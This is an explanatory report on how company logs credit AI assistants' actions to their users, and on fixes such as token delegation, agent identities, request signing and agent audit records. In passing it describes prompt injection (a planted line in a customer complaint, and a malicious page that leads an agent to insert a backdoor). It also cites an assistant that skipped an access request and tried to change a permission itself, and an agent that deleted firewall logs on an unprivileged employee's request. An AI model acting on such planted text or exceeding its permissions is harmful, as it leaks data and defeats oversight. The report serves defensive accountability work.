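# Telling AI assistants' actions apart from users' actions in company networks: logs, outgoing data and blind spots

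## Why do ordinary logs credit an assistant's actions to its user?

The AI assistants that employees use at work run on language models (software that takes in text and generates more text). The first assistants answered questions in a chat window. Many current ones also read files, run commands, send messages and query outside services, often through the employee's own account. Companies have long kept logs of file access and email, and investigators turn to them when something goes wrong. These logs record which account was used, so if a person and a program share an account, an entry under it may describe the work of either.

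Attribution means working out whether the user or the assistant took an action. This is difficult partly because of how assistants work and partly because of where logs get the names they record.

### The agent loop

An assistant that acts is an *agent*, meaning software in which a model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (*AgentSight*, 2025) divide an agent into a model, a set of tools and a control loop that passes text between the model and the tools. Canale and Soulis (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026) use nearly the same definition and point out that it covers a homemade script of a few dozen lines as well as a commercial product.

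The model itself never opens a file. It takes in text and returns text, and some of that text is a request for a *tool call*, such as reading a document or running a command. A separate program does the reading. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The user types a request. The agent program adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which also holds standing instructions, a note on the working environment and a list of available tools.
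2. The program sends the prompt to the model through a model API, the network interface that accepts text for the model and returns its response.
3. The response is either a final message for the user or a tool call, for example a command that prints the contents of a file.
4. If it is a tool call, the program executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The program sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call.

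According to Bolin, a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so one typed sentence may produce hundreds of log entries. With each new model call, Codex sends the conversation so far, including the text of any file that a tool has read, rather than relying on the provider's server to store it. The total volume sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, until Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

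### Where the parts run

The model usually runs on a model provider's servers. The loop and the tools can run in several other places, and which records exist depends on where they run.

Codex comes as a command-line program for the laptop, an extension to a code editor and a cloud service. The laptop versions run commands on the employee's machine with the employee's rights. An assistant in a browser can click and type in pages where the user has already signed in, and the website receives much the same requests as it would from the user's own clicks. Assistants inside office software often run on the office vendor's servers, where the mail and documents they read are stored, so the laptop may show little beyond its normal connection to the office service. GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests on remote machines. Canale and Soulis exclude such agents from the scope of their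 laptop detector because the agents leave no trace on the laptop. Programs such as Ollama run the model on the laptop itself, so no text needs to go to an outside model provider.

An assistant can use tools from other makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect an assistant to "MCP servers", programs that each offer some tools or data, such as a customer database or a mailbox. Some of these servers are remote. Others start on the user's laptop and, according to the MCP documentation that Canale and Soulis quote, run with the permissions of the user's account. Bolin adds that the Codex sandbox, a set of limits on what a command may touch, applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so an MCP server has to enforce its own limits. The person, the assistant and several MCP servers from different makers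 may therefore all act under a single employee account.

### The records a company already keeps

Most of the relevant logs predate agents. A company of any size is likely to keep some version of these:

| Log | What an entry holds | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Time, device, network address | The account whose password, key or token the system accepted |
| File | File, operation, time | The account whose session requested the file |
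| Mail | Sender, recipients, subject, time | The mailbox that sent the message |
| Process | Program, command, the program that started it | The account under which the program runs |
| DNS (the lookup of server names) | Server name, time | Usually no person, only a device address |
| Web proxy (a relay for web traffic) | Server, time, volume | The account or device that connected |

A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects copies of these logs in one place, where investigators can search them by account, device or time. It can join entries that share a name or an address, but it cannot supply a field that none of the original logs contained.

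Network logs are also limited by TLS, the encryption that protects most network connections, which prevents equipment between two programs from reading what they exchange. Unless the company has set up its proxy to decrypt traffic, the proxy log shows which server a laptop contacted and how much data moved, but not the text. Canale and Soulis note that network logs also don't show which program on the laptop opened the connection, and that a provider may use a delivery network that also serves unrelated sites. These gaps make it hard to find unapproved tools and to track approved ones.

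### The complaints folder

In an invented example, an analyst at a kitchen appliance maker, with the account m.terhune, uses an assistant on her laptop. A shared folder holds 46 customer complaints from the third quarter. She asks the assistant to summarise them and email the summary to the hinge supplier, then leaves for a meeting.

The first model response requests a listing of the folder. The second requests twelve files whose names mention doors, hinges or refunds, including a spreadsheet with customers' home addresses. The third requests a search of the address book, which returns two contacts at the supplier, a quality manager and a general sales inbox. The fourth contains the summary and a request to mail it to the sales inbox. The fifth is a short message telling the analyst that the job is done. The analyst's one sentence led to five model calls and fifteen tool calls.

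The file, mail and proxy logs now contain these entries:

```
FILE   09:14:11  user=m.terhune  op=read
       path=/complaints/q3/door-hinge-0412.docx
FILE   09:14:11  user=m.terhune  op=read
       path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx
       [ten more reads by m.terhune, all by 09:14:13]
MAIL   09:15:38  from=m.terhune  to=sales@hinge-supplier.example
       subject="Q3 complaints: summary"
PROXY  09:15:44  user=m.terhune  host=api.model-provider.example
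       sent=678 KB  received=24 KB  duration=101 s
```

These entries are accurate, because her account did read the files, send the mail and open the connection. But she typed no file name or address, and none of the three logs records who picked twelve files out of 46, or who chose the sales inbox over the quality manager. Twelve reads in two seconds suggest software, but they would look much the same if she had selected twelve files and copied them to her laptop.

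The proxy entry can mislead an investigator in a different way. The twelve files contain about 196 KB of text, but 678 KB left the laptop because the program sent that text again with each of the last two model calls. An investigator who took 678 KB as the size of a leak would overstate it more than threefold and still not know which files were sent.

The remaining logs help only a little. The sign-in log shows the analyst signing in at 08:52 but has no entry for the assistant, because it reused her session. The DNS log shows that her laptop looked up the provider's domain name. A process log, if the company keeps one, shows the assistant's program running under her account. This is evidence that the assistant was active at the time, but it doesn't link the assistant to any particular file or to the mail.

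### Where the name comes from

The file server checks whether a request carries a valid session for m.terhune and writes the name from that session into the log. It doesn't check who composed the request. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post by a company that sells sign-in software, describes the same effect with tokens, the digital passes that let one program use another on a person's behalf. An agent may hold a token in the user's name, so the log can read as "user X did Y" when the agent did Y. This arrangement is called *delegated access*, and its appeal is that nobody has to create a new account.

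Software was acting under people's names before AI agents arrived. In *Media Analysis and Transformation Service*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Strategos (2023) reported file-access events that carried active users' IDs but the application ID of a Microsoft background service. The only hints that software had acted were that application ID, the program's own label for itself and some nearly identical timestamps. Another forum question, *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, quotes Microsoft's documentation on the two events that record someone opening or previewing a file. Both mean that "a user's call led to a read of the file", and which one is logged doesn't reliably show what the user intended.

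Systems "often" log an agent's actions and a person's indistinguishably, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) goes too far in claiming that when an agent uses a person's credential, the two are indistinguishable in every downstream log. The application ID in the Strategos case was a clue, though a poor one, and some newer logs do much better. Red Canary, a security company, reproduces a record from Purview, Microsoft's audit and compliance product, of an email that an agent sent on behalf of a person, and the record has separate fields for the agent. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports that the audit log of GitHub, the code-hosting service, has a field that marks whether the actor is an AI agent and another that links the event to an agent session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes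 credentials that name both the person and the agent, but these require the agent to have its own identity, which the assistant in the complaints case lacks.

Weak survey evidence suggests that agents often use accounts that are not their own. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 31% said that agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% that they use shared service accounts and 36% that they get a dedicated identity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

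The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release for that survey, reports its best-known figure, that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell AI agents from humans. That 68% is everyone except the 32% who said they could do so "very clearly", so it may include people who manage it most of the time. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the context or initiator. Both results can be true, because a log that names the analyst leads back to the person who started the task but doesn't show that an assistant did the rest.

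### Who acted, on whose instruction, and what left

"Did the analyst do it?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is who acted. In the complaints case, the assistant's program read the files and sent the mail, following tool calls in the model's responses. The second is on whose instruction it acted. The analyst asked for a summary and a mail to the supplier, but she did not ask for the refund spreadsheet. Deciding whether her request covered it takes judgement and at least the text of the request. The third is what data left the company. The text of twelve files went to the model provider and the summary went to the supplier, but the mail log records only the second transfer.

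Answering the first question does not answer the second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes tasks that pass from a person to a coordinating agent, then to further agents, and finally to the tool that writes a record. Every step can carry a valid identity even when the link back to the task the person authorised is lost. The paper calls this the "attribution gap" and cites a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, with the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. That is far below the 69% above, probably in part because "across all environments" is a much harder test.

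Standards bodies are still consulting on this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and they ask the public how to link an agent's actions to human authorisation. The institute's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, means AI here), still gives the status as soliciting comments.

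### Four explanations for the same entries

Suppose the summary included some home addresses and a customer finds out. The investigator opens the file, mail and proxy logs and finds the entries above, which fit at least four explanations.

The assistant may have mistakenly included a spreadsheet that didn't belong in a supplier's summary. The remedy would then be narrower permissions, or a human check before mail leaves the company. Running the request again won't establish what happened. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may act differently even when the prompts appear identical.

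Or one of the complaints may have caused it. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, message or web page that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. Customers write the complaints, so one of them could have added a line asking for customer details in any summary. The model receives the analyst's request and the customer's words in the same prompt and may act on both. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but reads a malicious web page and inserts a backdoor instead. A monitor on the application shows a script that ran successfully, and a monitor on the operating system shows a process writing to a file. Neither record shows that the agent's purpose changed. If this happened to the analyst, changing her password won't help, and the company needs to find the complaint and every other agent session that read it.

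Changing the password matters a great deal if somebody stole the user's account. Investigators usually look for theft by checking for activity at odd hours, from unfamiliar addresses or faster than a person could work, but assistants produce all of these signs legitimately. Auth0 notes that an agent may use a different device or network address from the person who started the task, and that it can work in the background on permission the user gave earlier. A file read from a cloud server at three in the morning may therefore be the work of an intruder or of an assistant preparing a report that the user scheduled last week.

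The last possibility is that the analyst wanted the addresses to reach the supplier and asked the assistant to send them. The three logs don't show whether she asked for this, so she could falsely blame the assistant, and if she were innocent she couldn't use them to prove it. Only 6% of Baron's respondents assign responsibility to the user who started an agent when it does something unintended, yet that user's name is the only one in the analyst's logs.

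Replacing her name with the assistant's would hide who made the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent with wide permissions that installs software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. If the system records only the account that made the deletion, the log entry shows the agent but not the employee who asked for it.

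## How can an assistant be given an identity of its own?

To show who was involved, a log entry has to name both the analyst and the assistant. The company first has to give the assistant an *agent identity*, an account or credential that belongs to the agent and not to a person. Every service the assistant uses then has to accept that identity alongside the user's and log both. The account is easy to create, and most of the difficulty is in getting the services to record it.

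### Three credentials, three log entries

In the complaints case the assistant borrowed the analyst's session. Suppose the company had registered it under the name desk-assistant. The file log could then describe the same read in three ways, depending on the credential that the assistant presented:

```
Borrowed session
  09:14:11  user=m.terhune       op=read
            path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx

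Own account
  09:14:11  user=desk-assistant  op=read
            path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx

Delegated access that names both
  09:14:11  user=m.terhune  actor=desk-assistant  op=read
            path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx
```

An assistant can borrow its user's credentials without any setup. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. For a quick prototype, developers often give the agent an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. Anyone who has the string can use it, so the key doesn't identify the sender, and NIST warns that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A log entry under the analyst's key could come from the analyst, her assistant or someone who found the key.

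When an assistant has its own account, the log shows which software acted. That is enough for a job that runs every night with no user behind it. But if the assistant serves a whole department, the log entry no longer shows which employee made the request. The account also needs access to every folder those employees might ask about, so an employee could use the assistant to read a file that the server would refuse to open for her.

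Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its privileges for the wrong person. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permission directly. As with the agent that cleaned up the firewall logs, a log entry naming only the assistant's account would not have shown who prompted it.

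Sharing one account among several agents is even worse, because the log then doesn't show which person or which agent acted. Many respondents to Baron's survey reported shared accounts.

### Token exchange, step by step

A token for delegated access can either hide the agent or name it. OAuth is the usual standard for such tokens, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 8693. The specification distinguishes *impersonation*, in which the service that receives the token can't tell the agent from the user, from *delegation*, in which the agent keeps its own identity and visibly acts for the user.

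In the complaints case, delegation would work like this:

1. The analyst signs in, and the assistant's program obtains a token that identifies her. This is the *subject token*. It may contain a field called `may_act`, which names desk-assistant as a party that may act for her.
2. The program obtains another token that identifies desk-assistant. This is the *actor token*.
3. The program sends both to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It also states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
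4. The authorization server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy. It can use `may_act` to decide whether this assistant may act for this user.
5. If the request passes, the server issues a new token that names the analyst as subject and desk-assistant as actor.
6. The program presents the new token to the file server.

The contents of the issued token might look like this once decoded:

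```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.appliances.example",
  "aud":   "https://files.appliances.example",
  "exp":   1791796740,
  "scope": "complaints:read",
  "sub":   "m.terhune",
  "act":   { "sub": "desk-assistant" }
}
```

Each field is a *claim*. The first two identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and `scope` limits the token to reading complaints. `sub` identifies the person whose rights the assistant is using, and `act` identifies the assistant. Because this token is for the file server, the assistant needs another one to send the mail.

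RFC 8693 allows the agent's name to be left out of a token in two ways. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. Even when the program sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim to support RFC 8693 even if its product attributes every action to the user. A buyer would learn more by decoding a sample token and checking whether it names the agent.

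Another claim, `client_id`, identifies the program that requested the token, and it can remain when `act` is missing. Like the application ID in the Strategos case, it is a useful clue, but it identifies a registered program, which is not necessarily the agent that used the token.

An `act` claim also doesn't prove that an AI was involved. In some of the specification's examples the actor is an administrator's account, and in another the actors are ordinary services, so the company still has to keep a list of which names belong to agents.

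### When a second agent joins in

Suppose desk-assistant writes the summary and passes the mailing to another agent, mail-agent. The mail agent receives a token that already names the analyst and desk-assistant. It sends that token to the authorization server as the subject token, together with an actor token of its own. The server can then issue this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.appliances.example",
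  "aud":   "https://mail.appliances.example",
  "exp":   1791796860,
  "scope": "mail:send",
  "sub":   "m.terhune",
  "act":   {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "desk-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor in the token is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Read from the inside out, the token shows that desk-assistant acted for the analyst and then handed over to mail-agent. An investigator who finds home addresses in the mail would need both names, because mail-agent sent the message but desk-assistant chose the files.

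The nested actors serve only as a history. Jones and colleagues forbid services from using earlier actors in access decisions, so the mail server can apply a rule about mail-agent but not one about messages that originated with desk-assistant. The standard also leaves it largely to the authorization server to keep the history intact. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain over several exchanges. If one server writes a new `act` claim and drops the old one, the token is still valid but no longer includes desk-assistant.

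### What a service loses by ignoring the claim

A file server can accept the analyst's token without checking `act`. Software that handles these tokens normally skips claims it doesn't recognise, so no error appears. The server checks `sub`, finds m.terhune and writes the same log entry as it did for the borrowed session, even though the company has built an agent identity, a token exchange and a policy.

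The actor's identity can also be lost later. A server may use the actor to decide on access but have no log column for it, or it may log only the outermost actor. A SIEM may import the user field but not the actor field. *Why AI agent audit logs are different from application logs* (2026), from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, contrasts a typical log entry for a document read, which holds one user ID, with a fuller record that has separate fields for user, agent and delegation chain.

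The authorization server may still have a record of the exchange, which an investigator can try to match to the file log by time. This works poorly if the token stays valid for a long time. In the specification's delegation example, the token is valid for an hour. If the analyst opened some files herself during that hour, the file log would mix her reads with the assistant's, and the exchange record wouldn't show which were hers. Matching is reliable only if both logs include an identifier for the individual token.

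Cancelling the analyst's original token may not stop the assistant immediately. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so the assistant's token may keep working until it expires unless the company's system passes the cancellation on.

Even a complete log entry shows only which agent the authorization server issued the token to. Most of these tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them. If another program on the laptop copies the assistant's token, the log will list that program's actions under desk-assistant. NIST recommends a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to show that it also holds a matching secret key. This makes a copied token much less useful, unless the thief also copied the key.

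### What Amazon and Microsoft do

Many companies run agents on servers and software rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving each type of agent its own role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on. The role gets a recognisable name, such as agent-role-mailer, and a tag that marks it as an agent's. A company-wide rule should then prevent anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for people. Otherwise, an agent with its own identity could switch to a human one.

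The tag is a weaker mark than the role name. It appears in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, mainly for calls that manage resources, and only if the agent's session carries the tag. For other events, AWS advises investigators to search by role name and use the tag as a secondary filter. Searching by tag alone would miss some of an agent's actions, but searching by name depends on every developer having followed the naming rule. Companies also have to turn on logging for many data operations, which CloudTrail records separately from management calls.

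For an agent that acts for a user, AWS offers a service that takes the user's token from the company's sign-in system, verifies it and returns a token that identifies both. The agent never receives the user's own AWS permissions. AWS also describes a custom alternative built on Cognito, its sign-in product, in which the names swap places:

| Kind of token | `sub` holds | Where the other party appears |
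|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693, impersonation | The user | Nowhere, or only indirectly in `client_id` |
| RFC 8693, delegation | The user | The agent, in `act` |
| AWS's Cognito pattern | The agent | The user, in `onBehalfOf` |

An investigator who searches a mixed set of logs for `sub` would get people from some systems and agents from others. Both arrangements record the necessary information, but a SIEM has to map them to the same fields before anyone can count or compare the results.

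Developers need to take extra steps to trace actions through a chain of agents. When one agent takes on another's role directly, AWS advises developers to put the first agent's name into the session name, so that CloudTrail shows the link. When agents exchange messages through AWS's agent service, each runs under its own role, and CloudTrail doesn't show the chain. Developers then have to pass a shared identifier from one agent to the next and search for it afterwards.

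Microsoft took a different route with Entra ID, the directory in which many companies keep the accounts of their employees and programs. It added agent identities as new kinds of account, but Microsoft logs their events under names that administrators already know:

| What someone creates | Event in the audit log | Value of `agentType` |
|---|---|---|
| A blueprint, the template for an agent | Add application | `agenticApp` |
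| An agent identity made from a blueprint | Add service principal | `agenticAppInstance` |
| A user account for an agent | Add user | `agentIDuser` |

A service principal is the account that an application holds in the directory. Someone who reads only the event names could mistake a new agent for an ordinary application or, in the last row, for a new employee. The `agentType` property distinguishes agents from both, since any value other than `notAgentic` indicates an agent. It can appear for the party that initiated an event, the party that performed it and the account it affected. Another property links each agent to its blueprint, so a company that discovers a faulty blueprint can look for every agent made from it.

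Collecting these values means checking all four of Entra's sign-in logs, because an agent's sign-in may appear in any of them, depending on whether the agent acts with a user's permissions or its own. A program that fetches the audit log through Microsoft's interface receives the `agentIDuser` value only if it adds a particular header to its request. Microsoft also warns in its monitoring guidance that existing alerts and dashboards don't recognise the new values, so an agent's sign-in can be logged but go unnoticed.

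Microsoft's pages don't use the labels consistently. Its description of the log uses "agent ID user" only for an agent's user account, but the monitoring guidance uses it for agent identities in the service principal log. Before relying on an alert, a company should have a known agent sign in, then check which value appears in the log.

Entra's logs cover sign-ins and changes to the directory. They could show that desk-assistant signed in at 09:14, but the file service would still have to record which complaints it opened.

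### Work on common standards

The reversed names in AWS's Cognito pattern show why several engineers want a stricter standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications supply useful parts, including `act`, but no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom. The proposal puts each identity in a fixed field: `client_id` for the registered program, `sub` for the party that gave permission, and the `sub` inside `act` for the party using that permission. It also adds a label for the kind of actor, which would help distinguish agents from administrators.

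Prasad and colleagues concentrate on chains and define six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and whether the recipient can verify it. Full disclosure helps investigators, but it could also reveal a company's internal systems to every outside service in the chain (discussed under *What happens outside the company's own logs?*).

Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, not agreed standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it. McGuinness's draft dates from April 2026 and expires on 1 November, and the one by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. A company can build on RFC 8693 today, but two vendors' products may not preserve the same chain.

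NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage than its usual projects. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such work begins. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, drew more than 600 responses. Respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and Galluzzo said that more of them favoured extensions.

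In October 2026 NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have an identity distinct from its users, a link back to whoever launched it and a record that it can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It intends to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk, still describes the demonstration project as planned.

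### An assistant in the user's own browser

Token exchange doesn't help when the assistant clicks through pages in the analyst's own browser. When she signed in to her web mail, the site gave the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each request, whether she or the assistant presses "Send". The click doesn't involve an authorization server that could name the assistant as the actor.

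Public websites have the least control over whether an agent uses its own identity. NIST says they may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human, especially when the user has shared a password with the agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

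An employer has more options, since it can choose the browser and the assistant. It can give the assistant a separate browser profile and account, which identifies the software but again leaves unclear who asked it to act. It can also require the assistant to use the mail service's programming interface, where token exchange is possible, instead of the web page. Both options lose some of the convenience of an assistant that works wherever the user is already signed in. NIST notes a similar trade-off for agents that run commands under the user's local account, and says that using this account undermines the company's ability to prove who did what.

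Another way to mark the software is to sign its web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), which the IETF published as RFC 9421, standardises a way to sign selected parts of a web request. The agent's program chooses the parts, for instance the site's name, the path and the type of request, and signs them with a secret key. It then adds the signature, a list of the signed parts and usually an identifier for the key to the request. The website uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed those parts and that nobody has changed them since. This check still works if a machine in between alters other parts of the request.

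With such a signature, the website could identify the analyst from her cookie and the agent from its key. The website would have to log the key and have a trustworthy list of which keys belong to which agents. If every copy of a product shared the same key, the key would identify only the product, not her particular assistant.

Signing requests suits an agent that browses from its maker's servers, where the maker controls the key and all the traffic comes from the agent. The analyst's own browser would need a way to select which requests to sign. One click by the assistant can cause a page to send dozens of requests, and the page may send more after the analyst has taken over the mouse. If the browser signed everything while the assistant was open, some of her actions would look like the agent's. Other programs on the laptop might also be able to reach the key.

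A valid signature is good evidence that a request comes from an agent, but an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. If there is no signature, the website could look at behaviour, such as typing rhythm, pointer movement or the time between clicks. This gives a probability, and its usefulness depends heavily on the share of visitors that are agents. For example, if agents ran 500 of a hypothetical site's 10,000 sessions, a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people would flag 450 agent sessions and 190 human ones, so about 30% of its alarms would be false. It would also miss 50 agent sessions.

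That error rate might be tolerable for deciding when to show an extra security check, but it's a poor basis for disciplining an employee. Labelling a whole session as the user's or the assistant's also doesn't show who did what if the analyst typed the recipient's address and the assistant pressed "Send". That record has to come from the browser or the assistant itself.

### The right agent, but perhaps not the right act

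If every service in the complaints case had logged both names, the investigator could establish that desk-assistant read the refund spreadsheet with the analyst's authority, assuming nobody had copied the assistant's token. The logs would also help in checking whether her account had been stolen, because an intruder who used her password directly would leave entries without an actor. However, an intruder who signed in and gave instructions to her assistant would leave the same entries as she did.

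Three explanations remain: the assistant made a mistake, a complaint contained a planted instruction, or the analyst deliberately asked for the action. In each case, the same agent presents the same valid token for the same user, and the file server logs the same line. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an article about a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, reports that traditional identity monitoring may not capture prompt injection or unauthorised actions by agents.

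Tighter permissions can make it clearer what the user wanted. The token above allows desk-assistant to read all complaints, so its scope can't show whether the analyst wanted this particular file read. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for one action on one resource. With it, the company could issue permission to read only the door and hinge complaints. A person or program still has to turn "summarise the complaints" into that list of files, and if the model does it and lists the wrong files, the permission will cover the wrong files too.

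The company can also ask the analyst for approval before the agent takes a sensitive step. Auth0 describes a method where the agent's program requests permission, the analyst gets a prompt on her phone, and the agent receives a token only if she approves. The sign-in system logs the request and whether she approved it, refused it or let it expire. If the program attaches the same task identifier to the request and the later email, an investigator can connect the email to her approval.

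The Biometric Update opinion piece adds that the record should include what the person saw and cover only that. It also warns that an approval means nothing if the agent can press the approve button itself, which is a danger with an assistant that controls the user's browser. A tap on a separate phone or a fingerprint check is safer.

But the more often the prompt appears, the less reliable each approval becomes. NIST compares the effect to attacks in which criminals send sign-in prompts until a tired user accepts one, and it expects people to click "allow" by reflex to keep an agent working. If a prompt had asked the analyst, on her way to a meeting, to approve an email to the hinge supplier with the subject "Q3 complaints: summary", it would have matched her request, and she could have approved it without seeing the home addresses in the summary.

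## What do assistants' own audit logs record and omit?

If the file log lists desk-assistant as the actor, the investigator knows which software read the refund spreadsheet, but not why. To tell whether the cause was a mistake, a planted instruction or a deliberate request, she needs the analyst's words, the complaints as the model received them and the model's responses. The program that runs the agent loop handles all of this text, so it can keep a record that a file server can't. Vendors differ widely in how much of this text they keep.

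For each tool call, an investigator would want the time and these eight fields:

| Field | What it answers in the complaints case |
|---|---|
| User | Whose request started the task? |
| Agent | Which software acted, and in which version? |
| Session identifier | Which other calls belong to the same task? |
| Model version | Which model chose the action? |
| Tool and arguments | What exactly did the model request? |
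| Data touched | Which files, contacts or messages were involved? |
| Approval | Did the analyst agree to this step, or did a standing rule allow it? |
| Result | Did the tool succeed, and what did it return to the model? |

The session identifier should also link to the text of the analyst's request. Without this text, the record shows what the assistant did but not whether the analyst asked for it.

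### One tool call in full

Suppose desk-assistant writes a record whenever a tool finishes. This one, with invented identifiers, describes the mail to the supplier:

```
{
  "time":       "2026-10-12T09:15:38Z",
  "user":       "m.terhune",
  "agent":      "desk-assistant 4.2",
  "session_id": "s-7f3a",
  "prompt_id":  "p-01",
  "call_id":    "c-15",
  "model":      "example-model-2026-09-14",
  "tool":       "send_mail",
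  "arguments":  {
    "to":      "sales@hinge-supplier.example",
    "subject": "Q3 complaints: summary",
    "body":    "(full text, 2,940 characters)"
  },
  "data":       ["message m-88121"],
  "approval":   { "decision": "accept",
                  "source":   "standing rule" },
  "result":     "sent"
}
```

The arguments come from the model's response, so the model chose the sales inbox. The approval field shows that a standing rule allowed the email to be sent without prompting the analyst. Any home addresses that reached the supplier are in the email body, which the investigator can compare with the spreadsheet.

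The other fourteen tool calls have records of their own with the same `session_id`. If the file and mail services log that identifier too, a search for s-7f3a brings both sides together:

```
AGENT  09:14:11  session=s-7f3a  call=c-03  tool=read_file
       path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx
FILE   09:14:11  session=s-7f3a  user=m.terhune  op=read
       path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx
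AGENT  09:15:38  session=s-7f3a  call=c-15  tool=send_mail
       to=sales@hinge-supplier.example  message=m-88121
MAIL   09:15:38  session=s-7f3a  from=m.terhune
       to=sales@hinge-supplier.example  message=m-88121
```

This works only if the assistant's program sends the identifier with each request and the services log it. A service with no column for the identifier will drop it, just as it might drop the `act` claim. The mail is easy to match even without the identifier, because the mail system's message number appears in both records. The file read is harder to match, because the path and time alone can't distinguish it from the analyst's own reads.

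Entries that don't match are useful too. A read in the file log with no matching agent record may come from the analyst or from a program that the assistant's recorder doesn't cover. An agent record with no matching file entry suggests that the tool failed or that the file log has a gap.

The investigator needs the text of the whole session to test the three explanations. If the analyst asked for customers' addresses, her prompt contains the request. If a complaint contained a planted instruction, the instruction is in the text that `read_file` returned. If the investigator finds neither, a mistake by the assistant is the most likely explanation. However, many products leave this text out of their logs unless the company asks for it.

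### A common format: OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting telemetry, has conventions for generative AI that give these fields common names, so that a company with several assistants doesn't have to translate between each vendor's names. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one timed step with a start, an end and a list of attributes. Spans from the same request share an identifier, and each points to the span that started it. Together they form a tree called a *trace*.

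The complaints task would produce 21 spans, one for the whole task, five for model calls and fifteen for tool calls:

```
invoke_agent desk-assistant
  chat                            model call 1
  execute_tool list_folder
  chat                            model call 2
  execute_tool read_file          12 spans
  chat                            model call 3
  execute_tool search_contacts
  chat                            model call 4
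  execute_tool send_mail
  chat                            model call 5
```

A model-call span can record the model the program requested, the model that responded and the amount of text sent in each direction. The two models can differ because programs often request a general name that the provider maps to its latest version. A tool span records the tool's name. A conversation identifier can link several traces from one session.

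The conventions make recording content optional. By default, a trace leaves out the standing instructions, prompts, responses, and tool arguments and results. This is sensible because traces usually go to engineering systems that many employees can open, and the text may contain passwords or personal data. But a file path is a tool argument, so the default trace for the complaints task would show twelve calls to `read_file` but not which files the assistant read.

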